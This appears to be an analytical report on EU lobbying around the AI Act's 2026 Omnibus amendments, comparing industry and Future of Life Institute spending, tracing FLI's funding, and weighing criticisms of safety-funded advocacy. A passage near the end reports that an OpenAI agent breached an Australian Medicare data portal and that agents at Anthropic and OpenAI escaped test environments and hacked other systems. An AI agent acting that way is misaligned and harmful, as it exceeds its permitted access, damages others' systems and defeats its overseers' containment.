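The Commission published the AI Omnibus, its proposal to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. More than 133 organisations and experts had already urged the Commission not to reopen the law. EDRi and its partners ran a billboard campaign across Brussels on the day of publication.

Their most specific fight was over Article 49(2), which the Commission wanted to delete. The Act lists sensitive areas, such as recruitment, in which AI systems are normally high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that its system falls in one of these areas but poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A company whose software sorts job applications into folders could decide this and skip the high-risk requirements without anyone's prior approval. Article 49(2) only requires the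 provider to enter the system in a public database. Without that duty, providers would still have had to document their reasoning, but authorities would have needed to know about a system before they could ask to see the documents.

Access Now and EDRi were listed first among the roughly 60 organisations and experts who wrote to the EU institutions in February 2026. The European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators* reproduces the letter. The signatories argued that without registration, authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, or notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. They also argued that careful providers would lose business to rivals who opted out quietly, and that people affected by a system could not challenge an exemption they had never heard of. They weighed these harms against the Commission's own estimate that deleting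 the requirement would save each company €100, since registration took at most two and a half hours on average.

The argument was strong because it did not depend on how dangerous AI is. Even a supporter of lighter regulation could agree that a company that exempts itself from the rules should disclose it. Besides the usual digital-rights groups, the signatories included the consumer organisation BEUC, public-sector unions, an investors' alliance and Norway's equality ombud. Neither FLI nor The Future Society signed.

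Both Parliament and the Council restored the duty in their negotiating positions, but required less information in the database. Forty groups, again including EDRi and Access Now, objected to the reduction in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, sent shortly before the final negotiations. They asked the institutions to restore the original requirement in full and to reject the Omnibus altogether.

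They got neither in the deal the institutions reached on 7 May 2026, which kept the registration duty in its thinner form. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text of the regulation, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", which is very close to the letter's argument. It also deletes two items from what providers must enter: the summary of their grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available.

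EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with Access Now and seven other organisations, describes the first loss as the removal of the provider's reasons. This is slightly overstated, because the entry must still identify which Article 6(3) condition the provider relies on, though it no longer has to explain why that condition is met. The second loss undoes one of the letter's main arguments, because the database will no longer show whether exemptions cluster in particular countries. BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* likewise welcomed the decision to keep registration but regretted the reduced content.

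The campaign probably made a difference. The groups focused on one provision and asked for specific paragraphs of the proposal to be removed, and within weeks both legislators rejected the Commission's proposed deletion. But the deletion would have saved little, which made the Commission's position easy to abandon, and the letters don't show what MEPs and governments were hearing from others.

On the rest of the Omnibus the results were poorer:

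- **Delay.** The requirements for high-risk systems in the listed areas, due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products the date is 2 August 2028. The rights assessments that the groups had sought since 2021 survived, despite pressure from industry, but deployers need not carry them out until the new dates.
- **Oversight.** Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, must now get an AI system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. That authority must obtain it from the company if necessary, "without undue delay". The groups had wanted these bodies to keep the power to ask companies directly.
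- **Machinery.** AI in industrial machines moves out of the Act's main regime and under machinery law, after pressure from industry and the German government. The Commission must write equivalent requirements for it by August 2028. The provisions it has to carry over concern the design, documentation and monitoring of systems, and don't include the deployer's rights assessment. A wider attempt to move other products out failed.

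The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. EDRi accepted that the harms were severe but objected to adding bans at the last minute to a supposedly technical law, when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) warned that a "headline ban" should not distract from the weaker safeguards elsewhere, and called on Parliament and the Council to reject the deal.

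Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that the Council followed on 29 June and that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems.

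## Spending compared with industry, and the criticism of safety-funded lobbying

Tech companies and their trade associations declare about €151 million a year for lobbying the EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated this total from Transparency Register entries in October 2025, and counted 890 full-time equivalents. The total was €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) attributes part of the rise to the arrival of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI in Brussels. Meta declared €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*).

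FLI declared €446,619 for 2024 and 3.25 full-time equivalents.

| | Declared by industry | Compared with FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Tech sector's annual lobbying costs, October 2025 | €151 million | About 340 times |
| Tech sector's lobbying staff, October 2025 | 890 FTE | About 270 times |
| Annual costs of the 23 biggest tech spenders, June 2026 | €73 million | About 160 times |
| Meta's annual costs, June 2026 | €10 million or more | At least 22 times |

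The June 2026 figures come from LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a joint study with Corporate Europe Observatory. The study covers only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million, so the €73 million does not mean that tech lobbying has shrunk. Across all industries, 173 registrants reached that level and declared a total of €381.75 million. Tech spent the most, followed by finance at €66.75 million. Amazon's budget grew by €2 million in a year, more than four times FLI's total EU spending.

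Adding other non-profits narrows the gap only a little. The Future Society declared 2 FTE in 2024 and EDRi declared 5.5 for 2020. Together with FLI, they have 10.75 FTE, and the tech sector has more than 80 times as many.

### How rough the ratios are

The industry total covers all digital policy, including telecoms, consumer law and the rules for online platforms, and the register does not list spending on the AI Act separately. FLI's figure also includes its campaigning on autonomous weapons. But even if only a tenth of the industry's money went on AI and all of FLI's did, industry would still be spending about 34 times as much.

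FLI's figure probably leaves out some money that reaches Brussels through other groups. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a grant-search site that uses American tax filings, lists a $120,000 grant to The Future Society for "advocacy around the EU AI Act". The site's dates are unreliable, so the year of the grant is unclear. If FLI actually spent double what it declared, the tech sector would still declare about 170 times as much.

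The two campaign groups use the bottom of each cost band, which makes their totals too low, but double counting has the opposite effect. DigitalEurope, one of the ten biggest spenders in the October study, has many of the large tech companies as members, and some of its budget may also appear in those companies' entries.

LobbyControl and its partner stress that companies understate their lobbying costs, but their own evidence is mixed. In 2025 they complained to the register's Secretariat about suspicious entries across all industries, and the complaint led to changes worth €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of this was spending that companies had left out. The rest was overstated spending or belonged to entries that disappeared from the register. For the 2026 study, they dropped 16 of the 189 entries because the declared costs looked implausibly high, which makes the remaining total more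 credible.

### Access to officials

The gap in access is smaller than the gap in money, but still large. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* puts industry's share at 86%. Google alone had ten meetings that year. FLI's entry listed seven meetings on all subjects for roughly its first four years on the register.

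MEPs had disclosed 277 meetings on AI for 2023 by mid-October, 185 of them with industry. Civil society had about 10%, down from 13% in the 2019–2022 period. Most MEPs did not yet have to publish their meetings, so industry and civil society both probably had more meetings than these figures show.

Industry had seven meetings with the Commission for every one that civil society had, a far smaller imbalance than the one in spending. Officials seem willing to see small groups that know the subject. But money also buys much that meeting counts don't measure. During the final negotiations, Meta sent member states a 134-page document that set the three institutions' texts side by side and added its own wording for dozens of articles. By comparison, FLI had drafted four articles in 2022.

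Companies can also refuse to cooperate. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that, while experts were drafting the Code of Practice, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Because the code was voluntary, the Commission needed the big developers to sign it for it to matter, and no non-profit had comparable leverage.

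Access has probably become more unequal since then. LobbyControl cites a Table.Media analysis in which the NGO share of meetings with commissioners' cabinets fell from 22% under the first von der Leyen Commission to 16% under the second. The Commission also held five "reality check" workshops while preparing its digital omnibus proposals, which included the changes to the AI Act. Of the 138 participants, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

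### Where FLI's money comes from

FLI could afford to spend much more in Brussels than it does. Its entry in the German lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows about €38.5 million in donations for 2025. All but €20,000 to €40,000 of that was an unrestricted gift from the Lightcone Foundation.

FLI itself created Lightcone. Siviq, a site that republishes American tax returns, has the foundation's return for 2022, the year it was formed. Lightcone had no employees, and its four directors were Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who make up four-fifths of FLI's board. It received $162.6 million from a related organisation. Kindora lists a grant of exactly that amount from FLI "to establish the Lightcone Foundation". (Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, is a different organisation, as its *Our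 2026 Fundraiser* page makes clear.)

Lightcone has been passing money back to FLI ever since. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* record $21.1 million in donor contributions for 2024, of which $21.05 million arrived as investments. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a grant to FLI of the same size. However, FLI put its 2024 income at about $85,000 in its annual report and wrote that its endowment covered the rest of its spending. Both figures make sense if Lightcone holds FLI's endowment, but a reader of the German register who did not know this would think FLI had one very generous outside donor.

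Most of the money originally came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who made FLI a large unconditional gift in 2021. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a cryptocurrency blog, describes it as a $1 billion donation of SHIB, a digital token. But FLI's tax returns show only $670.5 million in contributions from all donors that year, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, so FLI cannot have recorded Buterin's gift at more than that. FLI then lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022. If most of those losses were on the tokens, the gift brought in roughly $450 million.

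The grant to Lightcone was less than half of the $379 million that FLI spent in 2022, and ProPublica's summary does not list the other recipients. Lightcone reported $174.4 million in assets in a later return, apparently for 2024. That is ten times what FLI spent worldwide in 2024, and roughly what the whole tech sector declares spending on lobbying in Brussels each year.

Buterin's gift allowed FLI to operate on a much larger scale. In 2020 FLI spent $468,809 in total, slightly less than it spent on EU advocacy alone in 2024. It opened its Brussels office in mid-2021. The Politico profile that NEWS.am summarised in 2022 emphasised Elon Musk, who had funded FLI's early research grants, but all of FLI's donors together gave only $13.5 million between 2014 and 2020.

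### A voice for a few rich donors

One objection to this kind of lobbying is that it lets a handful of wealthy people decide which concerns reach lawmakers. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a version of this objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines how algorithms affect society. They criticise effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They argue that both receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions, and they name FLI and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as influential organisations in AI policy.

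The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replies that its donors do not set its policy. Its *Finances* page states that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions and that FLI takes no money from Big Tech or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. The page makes an exception for one donor, Skype co-founder Tallinn, who has been on the board since the beginning.

Buterin's behaviour supports FLI on this point, since a donor who controlled the group would hardly have needed to complain in public. In March 2026 he publicly criticised its turn to political campaigning and warned against coordinated political action with "big money pools", according to BlockEden.xyz. Buterin said FLI had justified the change by arguing that AI was advancing fast and that only aggressive political action could counter the lobbying budgets of companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI.

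This answers the charge that Buterin is buying policy, but it leaves the problem that very few people outside FLI could make it change course. FLI's directors also control the foundation that pays for nearly everything it does, so they can continue a campaign even if their largest donor objects.

Rights groups also depend on private wealth. EDRi gets most of its income from grants by foundations, which are unelected too. But its largest foundation grant in 2025 was only about a tenth of its income, so it has to satisfy several funders as well as its member organisations. FLI's funding is similar in kind but far more concentrated.

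The comparison with industry is the better defence. Companies have a direct financial interest in weaker rules and hundreds of times FLI's declared budget, and without philanthropic money fewer people in Brussels would have argued the other side. FLI also lost most of the argument about outside control, so it is hard to say that it bought the AI Act. Still, industry's greater spending doesn't make FLI any more accountable.

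### Remote dangers and present harms

Another criticism is that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from harm that AI is already doing. Some people in Brussels worried about this as early as 2022, according to NEWS.am's summary of the Politico profile. Loi and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. If a policy has a 1% chance of preventing human extinction, and one counts everybody who might ever live, its expected benefit is enormous. It outweighs almost anything a government could do for people alive today, including helping welfare claimants who have been wrongly accused.

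They object that the probabilities in this reasoning are personal judgements, often from surveys of experts, rather than observed frequencies like those of coin tosses. They also argue that a large enough benefit elsewhere cannot outweigh human rights, and that the method may overlook slower routes to disaster, in which rights violations weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against serious threats. AlgorithmWatch does not dismiss long-term risks, and accepts that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other. But it thinks this stops working once one side treats extinction as more important than everything else.

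This is persuasive as a criticism of how some philosophers and donors rank causes, but it fits FLI's work on the AI Act less well. FLI argued for general-purpose AI rules mainly by pointing to present problems, and it signed the rights groups' joint statement in 2021. It also wanted a broader ban on manipulative AI than the Commission's original proposal, which covered only "subliminal" techniques.

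Mark Brakel, then FLI's director of European policy, answered the criticism in the Politico interview by pointing to past failures. He mentioned plane crashes in which nobody could overrule the autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on an algorithm trained to maximise engagement. The crashes were a failure of conventional automation, and the algorithm was at most one of many causes of the riot. But his general point, that today's failures could become worse as systems grow more powerful, does not depend on multiplying tiny probabilities by trillions of future people. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, found FLI "sometimes a bit too worried about technology" but also pragmatic and knowledgeable.

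Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermists focus on risks that do not threaten companies' present business. Companies lobbying in Brussels did see a threat to their business. FLI wanted independent assessment before release, while Microsoft, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts from the rules for foundation models. Industry's own complaint was closer to the first criticism, that lawmakers were worrying about the wrong thing. Microsoft told the Commission to regulate the risk of applications, not the technology. An open letter from 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs, and one of its initiators was Cédric O, a former French minister and an adviser to Mistral AI. None of these arguments concerned who was paying for the campaign behind the rules.

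The debate over catastrophic AI risk may have left MEPs less time to resist the Act's exceptions for police, which the rights groups opposed. France, Germany and Italy resisted rules for foundation models late in 2023, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the dispute had derailed the negotiations. But the governments opposing the rules caused that delay, and national governments also wanted the police exceptions for their own reasons. There is little sign that anyone traded one issue for the other.

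Events in 2026 have made some of FLI's concerns look less remote. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. AlgorithmWatch published its paper before these events. An AI agent that breaks into computers is a present harm, and safety groups had been warning about this kind of failure. The incidents don't show that extinction is likely, however, and they don't lessen the harm to people whom a biased system has refused a job or a benefit.

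### Who works at the AI Office

The most recent criticism concerns officials rather than lobbyists. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, published by the news service MLex in March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. He wrote that the movement's focus on catastrophe was gaining influence there and could affect how the office regulates AI companies. He contrasted this focus with a rival tradition of AI ethics based on human rights.

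This could matter a great deal, because a regulator with limited staff has to choose which risks to investigate. An official who worries mainly about biological weapons may give less attention to discrimination, even though the same law covers both. But the part of the article readable without a subscription does not give the number of officials or explain what counts as a link, which could mean anything from having once attended a reading group to having depended on a safety donor for a salary.

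Safety donors pay to bring people into AI policy. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *2025 Grants* include support for the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy. Loi and colleagues cite a parallel in the United States, where Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The placement is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that Katz changed any of Heinrich's views. No public information connects FLI's grant to anyone in the AI Office's safety unit.

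The unit's make-up also has an innocent explanation. Its job includes supervising models that may pose systemic risks, and people who can test such models often learned to do so in the AI safety field. The main alternative is to hire from the companies themselves, which would create a more obvious conflict of interest. Hiring more people with a background in fundamental rights would reduce the worry without losing the technical skills.

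The Transparency Register has nothing on officials' own backgrounds, so the office's choice of cases will be better evidence. If the investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI go ahead, they will fit the safety agenda, but a regulator with no links to effective altruism might well investigate companies whose agents had hacked other systems. It would be stronger evidence if the office repeatedly passed over well-documented complaints about discrimination by general-purpose models. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to see such a pattern.
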